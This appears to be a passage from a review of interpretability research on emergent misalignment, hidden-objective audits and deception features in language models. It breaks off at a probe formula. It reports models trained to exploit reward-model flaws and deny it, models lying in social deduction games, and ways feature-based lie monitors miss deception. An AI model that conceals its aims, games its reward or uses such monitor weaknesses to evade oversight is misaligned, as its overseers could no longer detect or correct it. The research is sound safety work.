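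### Starting from a bad answer

Model diffing requires two versions of a model, and the features that change most between them may be unrelated to the bad behaviour. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) instead starts from particular bad answers and estimates which features made them likely.

One could test a feature by returning it to its average level, running the model again and checking whether the bad answer had become less likely. With about two million features, this would take about two million runs for each answer. The researchers approximated the result with a formula:

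$$\delta_{i,t} = -\,(\mathbf{g}_t\cdot\mathbf{d}_i)\,\big((\mathbf{x}_t-\bar{\mathbf{x}})\cdot\mathbf{d}_i\big)$$

Here $\mathbf{x}_t$ is the model's activity at token $t$ of the prompt, $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$ is its average activity over many prompts, and $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the feature's direction. The gradient $\mathbf{g}_t$ measures how a small change in the activity would change the loss on the answer. This loss falls as the answer becomes more likely. The score $\delta_{i,t}$ is therefore high when the feature is both more active than usual and increasing it would make the bad answer more likely.

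Suppose a feature is 3 units above its average, and each extra unit lowers the loss by 0.2. The score is $0.2 \times 3 = 0.6$, so returning the feature to its average should raise the loss by about 0.6. If the loss is the negative logarithm of the whole answer's probability, this increase would cut that probability by nearly half. The estimate assumes every unit has the same effect, so it can be far off for large changes.

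For each of 35 pairs of answers from a copy of the model trained on bad health advice, the researchers averaged the bad answer's score over the prompt and subtracted the good answer's. Both answers follow the same prompt, so the model's activity while reading the prompt is identical and only the gradients differ. The researchers were therefore looking for features that are already active as the model reads the question and that make the bad answer more likely.

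Dupre la Tour and Mossing steered with the top 100 features from each method. More of the features chosen by attribution could cause or reduce misalignment, and their average effect was larger. The features' directions were often close to those for words such as "murdering", "fraudulent" and "satan".

The top feature fires on long, heated political arguments, and the researchers named it the "provocative" feature. Adding it to a model that had shown no misalignment raised misalignment by 53 percentage points, more than any other feature they compared. It was also the top feature in a different model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't have, and adding it increased that behaviour by 40 points.

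This complicates the villain explanation. If the feature counts as a persona because angry opinion pieces have authors, then almost any style of writing would count as one. The common element may be a willingness to say extreme things, whether recommending a bank robbery or telling users that they are brilliantly right. The 53 points and the toxic persona's 57% come from different experiments, so comparing them doesn't show which feature matters more.

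### Where the behaviour comes from

Wang and colleagues attribute emergent misalignment to features the model learned in pretraining. To predict text from many kinds of speaker, a model needs features that represent what sort of person is talking. Fine-tuning on bad advice rewards any change that makes bad advice more likely, and strengthening an existing feature for bad characters is an easy way to do that. The same feature also promotes the character's other behavior, so the model starts making suggestions such as robbing a bank.

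They tested the middle step by adding the toxic persona feature to the original GPT-4o and measuring how well the model then predicted each training set. It predicted every set of bad advice better and almost every set of good advice worse. Fine-tuning on bad advice could therefore improve the model's fit to the training data by turning this feature up, even with no other change to the model. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) adds a reason why the change is so broad: general misalignment fits the training data better than narrow misalignment and is more robust to perturbations.

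Wang and colleagues trained versions of OpenAI's o3-mini to give bad answers using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own answers instead of giving it examples to copy. In fewer than one in ten cases, these models' written reasoning referred to a misaligned character, such as a "bad boy persona" or "AntiGPT".

Of the cases so far, this one comes closest to showing a model represent a concept, apply it to itself and act on it. GPT-4o's toxic persona feature responds to villains in web text and becomes more active when the model turns malicious, and inhibiting it reduces the malice. The evidence that the model applies the concept to itself is the weakest of the three. The averages used for ranking can include tokens from the user's question as well as the answer, so part of the rise in activity could come from how the model reads the question. The remarks about a "bad boy persona"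 are more direct evidence of self-application, but they come from a different model. Acting on the concept here also means writing nasty answers, which falls short of carrying out a plan.

Wang and colleagues presented the study at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations. Research from outside OpenAI now also supports the persona account. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models.

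### Other explanations

Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, explain emergent misalignment by superposition rather than by misaligned characters. If a direction for bad medical advice overlaps with one for cruelty, fine-tuning that shifts the model's activity along the first also shifts it somewhat along the second, even if nothing in the model represents a cruel adviser.

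The two accounts may be compatible. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) summarises the argument as being that features end up close together because their concepts occurred together in the pretraining text. Bad advice and cruelty might occur together because they come from the same characters. If so, the two accounts describe one process at different levels.

The same paper describes a sharper disagreement with Wyse and colleagues (2025), who think that fine-tuned models follow instructions more readily and also interpret their input as hostile. On that view, the model gives harmful answers mainly to comply with a user it treats as malicious, rather than to play a villain. The toxic persona feature's strong response to jailbreaks is also consistent with this view, because people who type jailbreaks usually want something harmful. Measuring the feature separately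 on the user's tokens and the model's would help decide between the two explanations.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that the model loses some of its ability to keep characters distinct and play them consistently. In one experiment, ordinary models answered a questionnaire about moral values while playing eight toxic characters. They scored low on care and fairness, but none of the characters reproduced the profile of the models trained on insecure code. This is evidence against the simplest version of the persona account, in which fine-tuning replaces the assistant with a stock villain. However, eight characters is a small sample, and insecure code was also unusual in OpenAI's study, where it led to a much lower misalignment rate than bad advice did and a different pattern of misbehaviour.

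If training on bad advice causes bad behaviour through persona features, blocking those features during fine-tuning should prevent it. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) reports that blocking a small set of features chosen by steering reduced emergent misalignment, but that the misalignment could return with longer training, apparently through other features that had the same effect. The features found by steering may be only the easiest of several ways for training to produce the behaviour.

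## Open-weight models: the documents behind the persona features

OpenAI has not published GPT-4o's weights or training data, so nobody outside the company can look for the text behind its toxic persona feature. Anyone can download an open-weight model and measure which documents activate its features, although the developers of the models below also kept their training text private.

### A first search in Llama and Qwen

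The earliest attempt was Arditi and Chen's *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* (2025). They worked on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, small models from Meta and Alibaba, and stopped when they learned that OpenAI was doing much the same work. They published their early results and SAEs, which other researchers then reused.

Each SAE had 131,072 features, a sixteenth as many as OpenAI's. Arditi and Chen trained them on the post-trained models, using a mixture of about 70% text from The Pile, 30% chatbot conversations and 0.5% bad medical advice and insecure code. OpenAI had trained its SAE on the base model, using only pretraining text.

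They fine-tuned both models on bad medical advice and recorded the activity at the last token before the assistant's answer. Subtracting the average before fine-tuning from the average after it gave a vector $\boldsymbol{\delta}$, which they compared with each feature's direction $\mathbf{d}_i$:

$$s_i = \cos(\boldsymbol{\delta}, \mathbf{d}_i)$$

They kept the 200 features with the highest scores. They measured each score at a token before the model's answer begins, so it can't reflect a reaction to the model's own nasty text.

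Arditi and Chen picked ten features per model by hand from the 200. The highest score among these twenty was 0.14, so none of them accounts for much of the change by itself. Llama's ten include features for jailbroken chatbots, manipulation, abusive relationships, supremacist boasting, scams and deliberate nonsense. Qwen's include two for sarcasm and others for torture, climate-change denial and fictional villains such as Sauron. None of the twenty labels describes a machine that rebels or takes over. The AI characters that do appear are chatbots that a user has told to break their rules. For example, Llama's "evil persona" feature fires on "Do Anything Now" prompts that ask for an evil character.

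Steering with a feature mostly produced behavior that matched the text that activates it. With the evil persona feature added, Llama asked for a nuclear meltdown when offered a wish. With the feature for abusive relationships added, it said that as ruler of the world it would cut disobedient people off from their friends and make them feel guilty, as an abusive partner does.

Arditi and Chen also set all ten features to zero in the misaligned models, which made misaligned answers much less common but did not eliminate them. Setting a feature to zero removes only the activation already present, whereas in the GPT-4o experiments OpenAI steered against a feature as strongly as it could. These features therefore seem to matter at their ordinary strength, which the GPT-4o experiments had left in doubt. However, Arditi and Chen describe no matching test with ten unrelated features.

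Some of the GPT-4o findings carried over less well. The chosen features rose more after training on bad medical advice than on good advice, but they rose a lot in both cases, which surprised the researchers. They tentatively guessed that the original chat models strongly suppress such features and that any further training slightly weakens the suppression. If so, a rise in one of these features is a poor warning sign unless the model can be compared with a well-behaved copy. SAEs trained only on pretraining text also revealed far fewer relevant features, even though OpenAI had found its features with an SAE trained that way. OpenAI's SAE was larger and trained on 200 times as much data, which may explain the difference.

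The results were fairly stable when Arditi and Chen repeated the fine-tuning from three random starting points. All ten Llama features were among the top 200 every time, but only five of the ten Qwen features were.

Nobody would have found some of these features from their automatic labels. Neuronpedia labels Qwen's fictional-villain feature "To", and one of its two labels for Llama's evil persona feature is "don". The Llama feature is active on about one token in 2,000.

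### Twenty-five features in four models

Vetter and colleagues reused the Llama and Qwen SAEs and added two Google models, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. They fine-tuned each model on subtly harmful answers about medicine, law or security, all written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For comparison, they trained other copies on good answers in the same field. This comparison cancels out features that rise with any training on medical questions, and so deals with the problem that Arditi and Chen ran into. On eight open-ended questions, the copies trained on harmful answers gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time, while the copies trained on good answers almost never did.

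Of the 200 features that rose most, the majority were unrelated to misalignment and concerned things like the structure of a conversation. Among the rest, features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play rose in all four models. Features for refusals, empathy and the assistant's identity fell.

The team chose 126 features by hand and added each one to a well-behaved copy of the model. Twenty-five of them produced misaligned answers with no more than 10% of answers incoherent. The table groups these 25 by their published descriptions and gives the highest rate of misaligned answers in each group.

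| Subject of the feature | Features | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks, role-play and assumed voices | 7 | 62% |
| Propaganda, rallying cries and grand declarations | 3 | 36% |
| Infidelity, gender roles and taboo subjects | 3 | 35% |
| Violence, abuse, trickery and ruthless methods | 5 | 21% |
| Emphatic or contrarian style | 2 | 15% |
| Sarcasm and parody | 4 | 11% |
| AI and science fiction | 1 | 4% |

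The counts partly reflect what the team was looking for, since it gave priority to labels about jailbreaks, harm, manipulation and mockery.

The 62% came from adding a Gemma 3 feature that fires on attempts to turn the assistant "evil" or "uncensored". With the feature added, Gemma called itself a harmful assistant and proposed cruel plans, sometimes noting that they were hypothetical. Training on bad advice never got this model above 35%.

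As a control, Vetter and colleagues steered 50 random features from the same top-200 lists in each of the three smaller models. The random features' best rates averaged 0.2% or less, against 2% to 5% for the hand-picked features. So the labels help, although most of the hand-picked features also did very little. The team reports no such control for Gemma 3, which had the most dramatic result.

As in GPT-4o, how much a feature had risen did not predict what steering it would do. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, argue that this is a general problem. They switched off single features in four model-SAE pairs. When this changed the output, predictions based on how a feature's activity tracks behaviour got the direction of the change right only 17% to 35% of the time, worse than guessing. Predictions from gradients were right 91% to 97%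 of the time. A feature that is active during bad behaviour may therefore be suppressing it.

### The one feature about AI

The Gemma 3 feature in the last row of the table fires on descriptions of AI and science-fiction futures, especially space colonies and dystopias. It makes words such as "apocalypse", "totalitarian" and "genocide" more likely. When the team trained Gemma on bad medical advice, only 20 other features rose more than this one. This is the most direct sign so far that a model trained on bad advice draws on stories about dangerous machines, since none of GPT-4o's ten features was about AI.

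Adding the feature had the weakest effect of all 25, but inhibiting it had one of the strongest effects in Gemma 3. Misaligned answers fell from 35% to 4% in the copy trained on bad medical advice, from 25% to 9% in the legal copy and from 27% to 7% in the security copy. In the medical and legal copies, inhibiting it reduced misaligned answers more than inhibiting the jailbreak persona did. Not just any strong intervention would be likely to do the same, because inhibiting the infidelity feature only reduced the medical rate to 29% and slightly raised the legal rate.

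Perhaps the feature contributes to many bad answers but can't produce them alone. Another possible explanation is the choice of questions. The eight questions come from Betley and colleagues and include one about ruling the world and one asking for thoughts on humans and AIs. A misaligned model could easily answer both by describing a dystopia, and inhibiting the feature might only stop it from writing about dystopias. The evidence so far is limited to one feature in one of four models, and separate results for each question would help to settle this.

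### A million web pages

To find text behind these features, Vetter and colleagues took a million web pages from Dolma 3, an open training collection. They could not use the models' own training data, but web crawls probably make up most of that too. The pages came already sorted into 24 topics, and the team drew equal numbers from each. It then ran every page through each model and ranked the pages by a feature's average activation over all tokens:

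$$Z_i(y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t} a_i(y_t)$$

Here $y$ is a page with $|y|$ tokens, and $a_i(y_t)$ is the activation of feature $i$ at token $t$. Averaging favours pages that are about the concept throughout over pages with one lurid sentence. The team ranked pages this way for 23 features and examined the top 1,000 for each. Gemma 3 alone took about eight days of computing.

The researchers sorted what they found into three broad themes:

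- dark villains, often in role-play or in character descriptions from fan sites
- domination and harm, including first-person accounts of abuse and reports by vigilantes who present violence as self-defence
- ways of writing, such as irony and mockery, on almost any subject

Features for jailbreaks also fired on pages about getting around restrictions. Blogs and opinion pieces on political or moral subjects, along with the fan pages, were the most common sources overall. Few adult pages activated any given feature, but those that did activated it strongly, sometimes only because adult advertising is pushy.

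Vetter and colleagues do not name science fiction or writing about AI risk among their themes. They give no counts for either, or for forum abuse, satire, crime or role-play, so readers cannot work out the proportions from what they published. Their topics are also too broad to help, since a story about a murderous robot would probably fall under literature or entertainment, along with romance and detective novels. They do not describe the pages that activate Gemma's feature for AI and science fiction, which would be the most interesting to read.

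Even the topic shares would need careful interpretation, because the team drew equally from 24 topics, whatever their share of the web. Adult pages made up about 4% of the sample for this reason. The study supports a looser claim, that these features respond mainly to human villainy, coercion and scorn. Claude 3 Sonnet's features for scheming gave a similar impression.

### Human-written text did not produce misalignment

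If a villain feature comes from pages about villains, training a model on those pages might make the model act like a villain. Vetter and colleagues tested this with one feature from each of Gemma 2, Gemma 3 and Llama. They took the 50,000 pages that most activated each feature and filtered them for quality and for harmful content. They had a model write a question that each page could answer, and kept the best 1,000 question-page pairs. They used GPT-4o-mini to remove menus and other website clutter, instructing it to preserve the content and tone.

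The models became incoherent before they gave many misaligned answers. The highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.6%, in a Gemma 3 run where 32% of answers were incoherent. Most of Llama's answers were incoherent at every setting. Training on the raw pages gave even worse results, and the models often produced text resembling a web page instead of an answer.

The team then had GPT-4o-mini write new questions and answers based on the same pages. After training on these pairs, Gemma 3 now gave misaligned answers 10.4% of the time, and just under 10% of its answers were incoherent. Gemma 2 gave misaligned answers 10.8% of the time after training on pairs derived from Gemma 3's pages, so the effect did not depend on matching the pages to the model.

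Pairs written from random pages, a further control, also caused some misalignment, perhaps because GPT-4o-mini was told not to add warnings or soften anything. Across four matched comparisons, the misalignment rate was 5.2% with pairs from the selected pages and 2.3% with those from random pages. The content of the pages therefore seems to matter, although each comparison rests on a single training run and only one was statistically significant on its own. All these rates are far below the 35% that Gemma 3 reached after training on bad medical advice.

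Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach an existing character to the assistant's role. A bad answer to a user's question shows the assistant itself doing harm, so training on it can link the assistant to that character, whereas a fan page about a villain describes someone else. But the successful question-and-answer pairs differed from the web pages in both format and wording, and the experiment doesn't show which difference mattered. Training on human-written answers to the same questions would help separate the two.

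In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote bad medical advice as code and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. The code versions caused about half as much misalignment on average, which is evidence that format affects misalignment.

They also think the persona explanation is overstated. In twelve combinations of models and training sets, a fine-tuned model behaved worse on prompts that the original model represented as similar to the training data. The rank correlation between a prompt's distance from the training data and how evil the answers were averaged −0.73. Models that were simply instructed to be evil showed no consistent pattern like this. This is a good argument against a wholesale switch to an evil character, but a weaker one against persona features, since a character strengthened by bad advice could still appear mainly in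 conversations that resemble that advice.

### What goes into an "evil" direction

In their 2025 work on persona vectors, Chen and colleagues found a direction for evil without using an SAE, by comparing a model's activity when it was told to be evil with its activity when it was told to be kind. Such a direction has no activating text to explain it, but researchers can check which SAE features are connected to it.

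*Concept Influence* (2026) does this through the training data by adapting influence functions, an established method for estimating how much each training example contributed to a particular output. It replaces the output with a direction, such as one for "evil", and estimates how much each example contributed to that direction. It can also group the examples by SAE feature.

The researchers applied it to a copy of Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on misaligned opinions, using a query about violent revenge. The features most closely tied to evil were for historical oppression, conspiracy theories, criminality and criticism of society. AI is missing from this list as well, but the list comes from one query and one set of opinions, and it describes the fine-tuning data rather than the text from which Qwen first learned about evil.

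The older method gave features for legal terms, tax relief and food. According to *Concept Influence*, such methods often pick out training examples that share words with the output instead of those that caused the behaviour.

### Activating a feature and having taught it

A similar mistake is easy to make with the million web pages. It is natural to read a list of villain pages as the place where the model learned villainy, but the ranking can't establish that. The activation $Z_i(y)$ comes from running a finished model on a page. Whether the page taught the feature is a question about two models:

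$$T_i(y) = m_i(\text{trained on everything}) - m_i(\text{trained on everything except } y)$$

Here $m_i$ is some measure of how well the model represents the concept. For almost any single page, $T_i(y)$ is close to zero, because the model can learn the same thing from thousands of other pages.

How strongly a document activates the feature can differ greatly from how much the model learned from it. A villain story written after training could activate the feature more strongly than anything in the training data, even though the model learned nothing from it. Training also changes a model most where it predicts badly. When training reaches a page full of villain clichés, the model may already predict them well and learn little, because it picked up the concept from milder and more varied text. That text would rank low because only a few of its sentences concern villains.

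Vetter and colleagues acknowledge that their method is correlational. They did check the effect of fine-tuning the model on a feature's top 1,000 pages, and the feature became more active, as expected, in 21 of 23 cases. This confirms that the pages can strengthen an existing feature, but showing that they can create one would be a much harder test.

Removing the text and retraining is a better test, but it can give disappointing results. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* describes removing the fine-tuning examples that several attribution methods ranked as most responsible for a behaviour, which was generally no more effective than removing random examples. Filtering did work in a case of emergent misalignment where the researchers already knew which data was bad. Villainy in web text is probably more like the cases that failed, because it is spread across so many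 pages.

Tice and colleagues tested this by pretraining models with and without discussion of AI, using about 20,000 hours of GPU time per model. The models trained without it made misaligned choices less often. Most of the removed text was presumably written by people, so human-written text that doesn't corrupt a model during fine-tuning may still shape it during pretraining. Tice and colleagues measured the models' choices but not their features. They have released the models, so someone could train SAEs on the filtered and unfiltered versions and check whether the filtered one lacks a feature like Gemma's for AI and dystopia.

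## Models known to be lying: whether deception features fire

The copies of GPT-4o trained on bad advice misbehaved openly, so people could notice it without looking at features. Lies are harder to catch because a convincing lie reads like an honest answer. To test whether features can expose a lie, researchers need cases where they already know the truth, usually because they gave the model the secret it is keeping.

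### The auditing game

Anthropic's 2025 paper *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* describes a contest in which one group of researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a hidden objective and four teams who knew nothing about it tried to work out what it was.

The objective concerned reward models, which developers train to imitate human judgements and then use to grade a chatbot's answers during training. The researchers invented 52 flaws that reward models might have, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They trained Claude on made-up blog posts and academic papers that described these flaws as real, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them. Claude also exploited the other five, which is good evidence that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models rather than 47 separate habits. The researchers also trained it never to admit this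 aim. When someone asked why it had put chocolate in a sushi recipe, it replied vaguely that chocolate adds depth of flavour.

Three of the four teams found the objective. The fastest, a single researcher, took 90 minutes. The researcher gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and browsed the active features until finding one that activated on the made-up documents. All three successful teams eventually found these documents and could read the list of flaws in them. The team that failed was the only one without access to the training data.

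The feature that exposed the model therefore represented flaws in reward models. None of the features Anthropic describes in its summary of the game represents deception, secrecy or scheming.

Anthropic was at first astonished by how well browsing features had worked, but then discovered that an ordinary search for documents similar in meaning to the team's sentence found the made-up documents just as well. Both the sentence and the documents are about AI behaving in unintended ways, so the feature may only have matched texts on the same subject.

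The chocolate omelette recipe provides better evidence. Searching the training data for similar text turns up only other recipes. But while the model was writing the recipe, features for reward-model flaws were active alongside those for cooking. Anthropic switched the reward-model-flaw features on and off and found that they were causing the model to add chocolate. An omelette recipe doesn't mention AI training, so these features were not just responding to the topic.

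However, this success depended on a favourable set-up. Anthropic had also trained the SAE on the made-up documents, which gave it ample opportunity to learn a feature for this secret. If a model picked up a hidden aim by trial and error during training, there might be no documents that state it, and the model's SAE might have no matching feature.

### An open copy, and 56 more models

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, repeated the training on Llama 3.3 70B and published the result. Their model was less likely than Claude to reveal its objective. When a model wrote the user's side of the conversation, Claude had sometimes revealed its objective, but Llama revealed almost nothing.

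The team then used Goodfire's public SAE, which had not been trained on the made-up documents. They summed each feature's activation at the assistant token across many prompts and looked at the 20 features with the highest totals. One of these, feature 30277, fired wherever the model exploited a flaw, such as when it put a country's population in brackets, added needless decimals, recommended a film or urged the user to vote. It also fired on the made-up documents.

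In the original Llama, this feature fires mainly on text about chemistry and technology, and on some text about machine learning. A label based on that text would probably be about science, giving an auditor little reason to look further. Sheshadri and colleagues already knew the secret when they picked this feature out of 20. They ran no auditing game and say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped an auditing team. They also report no steering experiments, so the feature may accompany the behaviour without causing it.

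A later, larger test, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, March 2026), used 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and to deny it. An AI agent investigated every version with various tools. It succeeded about 37% of the time using conversation alone, and over 50% of the time with tools that had another model write a wide range of prompts. SAE features generally helped less than these tools.

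In one case, though, features helped the agent identify the behaviour. Some versions subtly argued against AI regulation, and in one group of these the agent never found the behaviour through conversation. It guessed correctly after receiving a list of the features most active on 50 generic prompts, which included clusters for AI governance, regulatory frameworks and AI safety policy. As in the auditing game, the features showed the topic of the secret but not that the model was hiding something.

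### Concealment compared with confession

In 2026, an independent researcher used the open copy to look for features of concealment. The training data released with the model includes 3,573 pairs of answers to the same prompt, one that hides the objective and one that reveals it. The researcher averaged the model's activity over each answer, passed the average through Goodfire's SAE and compared the two groups. Some of the SAE's 65,536 features would differ by chance, so the researcher divided the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of features. Forty-three features passed, all more active in the concealing answers.

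The two features that the researcher describes respond to text that resembles customer service more than scheming. One fires on stock phrases about being designed as a helpful assistant, and the other fires on answers that praise the question and then drift away from it. The model dodges questions this way, but honest chatbots write the same way, so a monitor built on these features would raise many false alarms.

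The researcher also ran the same answers through the original Llama, which had not been trained to keep a secret. One feature no longer distinguished the two groups of answers, so its response probably came from the deceptive training. Half the difference remained for the feature that fires on praise, so part of the signal comes from the style of the answers.

The published code feeds the model each answer without the question, so the model is processing a few paragraphs out of context rather than hiding anything. If it has a feature for withholding what a user has just asked about, this test could easily miss it.

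The signal vanished when the researcher averaged over whole conversations. This is unsurprising, because the two versions of a conversation are identical up to the final answer. Suppose the conversation has $n$ tokens and both answers have $m$. If $\bar{\mathbf{r}}$ is the average activity over the answer and $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$ the average over everything, then

$$\bar{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{conceal}}-\bar{\mathbf{x}}_{\text{confess}}=\frac{m}{n}\left(\bar{\mathbf{r}}_{\text{conceal}}-\bar{\mathbf{r}}_{\text{confess}}\right)$$

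When a 200-token answer sits in a 1,000-token conversation, averaging shrinks the difference to a fifth, which ordinary variation between conversations can easily hide. The code also cuts texts off at 512 tokens, so if the researcher kept that limit for whole conversations, the average may often have left out the answer. A monitor that averages over a long chat is therefore likely to miss a short lie.

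### Lies in a social game

Other researchers started from features whose labels mention deception and checked whether those features fire when a model lies. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) adapts the party game Secret Hitler to test this. The model reads a fictional record of earlier rounds and learns that it is secretly the leader of the Fascist team. The other players then demand to know which side it is on. It wins if they elect it, which they are unlikely to do if it tells the truth.

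All 38 models lied at least once, though some had only a few chances to lie. Grok 3 lied in just 2 of 10 games. The prompt tells the model to play ruthlessly to win, so lying here comes close to following instructions.

For Google's Gemma 2, DeLeeuw and colleagues used Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs. Only a feature for secrecy in interactions fired reliably. Features labelled "deception and betrayal", "deception and manipulation", "falsehoods in political speech" and "misinformation in news contexts" did not fire during most of the lies. They give no firing rates, so "most" could mean 60% or 99%. They also don't report whether the secrecy feature fired for players who told the truth. It probably would, since the prompt is full of secret roles.

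They then used Goodfire's service to steer over 100 features of Llama 3.3 70B in a snails-and-slugs version of the game. Llama, playing the slug leader, kept claiming to be a snail even with deception features at their lowest setting. Steering a banana feature stopped Llama from mentioning bananas, so the tool was working.

One of the steered features was "Tactical deception and misdirection methods", which Berg and colleagues also used in their experiments on consciousness claims. They suggested that such features might be part of a general honesty axis. Llama lied about its team when this feature was steered to either extreme, which counts against that idea. But DeLeeuw and colleagues mostly changed one feature at a time and published no counts, so they could have missed a moderate drop in lying.

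An appendix lists three exceptions:

- Suppressing three features together sometimes stopped the lie, but left the text badly garbled.
- Strengthening a feature for "Articles and linking words in formal declarations" made Llama confess in the style of a public apology.
- Strengthening a feature for "People falling for deception or trickery" made Llama lie on prompts where it otherwise told the truth.

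The last of these is the only sign in the study that strengthening a feature with a deception label can produce a lie. The second shows that a feature can have a large effect on honesty even if its label has nothing to do with honesty.

The team had more success when it ignored labels. It gave Llama 149 prompts that invited insider trading, and the overall pattern of feature activity clearly separated the cases where Llama made the trade from those where it refused. But the features that differed most were for quantity fields, securities regulation, financial transactions and trading code, so they distinguish trading from refusing to trade rather than lying from telling the truth.

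### A similar game with a different result

Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Among Us*, got better results from Goodfire's SAE for the same Llama model. In their game, impostors secretly kill crewmates and then try to deflect suspicion at meetings. To select features, they took factual questions with ready-made answers, added an instruction to pretend to be honest or dishonest, and chose the features that differed most between the two versions. They then tested how well each feature distinguished impostors from crewmates. A score of 0.5 is again chance, and a score near 0 means the feature separates the two groups reliably but in the wrong direction.

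| Feature label | Score |
|---|---|
| The assistant should promote and embody honesty | 0.967 |
| Acts of deception and dishonesty | 0.851 |
| Discussion of manipulation, fraud or deceptive behaviour | 0.675 |
| Contexts involving deception, lying or questioning truthfulness | 0.182 |

Four other features, all connected with honesty, scored exactly 0.500, probably because they never fired.

A feature with "deception" in its label can detect deceivers fairly well, at least when researchers use labelled examples to choose it. But it may not be detecting the deceit itself. An impostor's prompt tells the model that it is an impostor, and Golechha and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that their methods might be picking up that role instead.

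Steering failed here too. Weak steering left the impostors playing as usual, and stronger steering made them hallucinate. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) had more success when it steered Llama's impostors along an honesty vector instead of individual SAE features. Their win rate fell from 51% to 5% with one method and to 20% with another. The paper found no measurable loss of ability with either method, so the impostors probably didn't lose just because they played badly. Since some interventions do change the model's deceit, the failures with SAE features seem to be due to the choice of direction or the steering method.

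### Why a deception feature can stay silent

The feature that scored 0.182 was *more* active in the honest players. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso suggest that it may respond when someone is analysing deception rather than carrying it out. This makes sense in Among Us, where crewmates spend meetings arguing about who is lying while impostors try to sound innocent.

The same thing could happen with many deception features. Their labels come from passages that call something a lie, such as a novel in which the narrator says that a character lied, or a news report about fraud. The lie itself usually doesn't mention lying. When Gemma 2 lied about its team, it said it was a Liberal and praised open government. To write that speech, a model needs a good representation of how a sincere Liberal talks. It must also keep track of its real role somehow, but not necessarily with the direction it uses for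 stories about liars.

A result from DeLeeuw and colleagues supports this. They had Gemma read some lies from an earlier experiment, in which GPT-4 had hidden its insider trading from its managers. Gemma's deception features mostly didn't activate there either, although Gemma was only reading the lies rather than telling them. The features may respond to talk about lies but not to the lies themselves, whoever tells them.

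Deception features may also fail to fire for other reasons. The model may settle on the lie before it starts to answer, so a researcher who checks only the answer would miss the feature firing. The model may not represent a bluff in a game as deception, just as people don't usually call poker players liars. Or the relevant feature may have an unexpected label, like the one for inner conflict that was active when Claude 3 Sonnet claimed to have forgotten a word. Comparing feature activity when the model uses the same false sentence as a bluff in a game and as a lie to a customer would help separate these explanations.

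### Features kept because they flip an answer

If labels are unreliable, researchers can choose features by what they do. Lim, Leow and Chia (2026), in *Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models*, tried this on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, using a relative of the SAE called a transcoder. Whereas an SAE rebuilds the activity it is given, a transcoder takes the input to a layer's MLP, the part of the layer that processes each token separately, and predicts its output:

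$$\text{SAE: } \hat{\mathbf{x}}(\mathbf{x})\approx\mathbf{x}\qquad\qquad \text{transcoder: } \hat{\mathbf{y}}(\mathbf{x})\approx \mathrm{MLP}(\mathbf{x})$$

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders both use a small number of active features. A transcoder's features stand in for a step of the model's computation, so researchers can estimate how much each one contributes to features in later layers and draw the connections as a graph.

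The team wrote 100 prompts that give the model a secret word, tell it to keep the word hidden and then have a user ask for it. The team counted an answer as deceptive if the model withheld the word. This is a broad use of "deceptive", since a model that withholds the word is following its instructions.

To find features, the researchers started from prompt words such as "hidden" and "confidential" and followed the graph to features related to secrecy, concealment or negation. They steered these features and kept the ones that flipped the answer. The resulting list has 112 entries but only 108 distinct features, because a few appear more than once. Only two labels mention deception, while more than two dozen are just "secret".

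They then took the ten features that were active on the most prompts. Steering against them made the model reveal the word every time it had previously withheld it. Steering towards them made it withhold the word in 21% of the cases where it had previously revealed it, but also made it reveal the word in half the cases where it had previously withheld it. For comparison, the team steered 100 random groups of ten features from the rest of the list, and the ten most common features did significantly better.

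Part of this result is circular, because the researchers selected the features for changing the answer when steered. The comparison with random groups avoids this particular problem, because every feature in it had passed the same test.

But the comparison has a different flaw. Lim and colleagues steered by adding or subtracting five times a feature's current activation, $a$:

$$a' = a \pm 5a$$

If a feature's activation $a$ is zero, steering changes nothing. The ten most common features were active on 71% of the prompts on average, so steering changed about seven of them at a time. Every other feature on the list was active less often, and many may have been inactive on most prompts. The result could therefore mean only that steering works better on active features. A fairer control would be ten features that are active just as often but unrelated to secrecy.

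The team also picked out two features, one for obscuring information and one for secrets, that feed into more of the graph's other features than the rest do. Steering against this pair revealed the word in every case, compared with an average of 45.8% for the 28 possible pairs among the other eight features. They report p < 0.001, but a pair chosen at random would rank first among 29 about 3% of the time.

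It is also unclear whether these features represent a decision to deceive. The search for them began from the words of the instruction to keep a secret, so steering against them may just make the model lose track of that instruction.

### Linear probes as lie detectors

Researchers who only want to detect lies can skip features and train a classifier directly on the model's activity. The simplest kind is a linear probe:

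$$p=\sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}+b)$$

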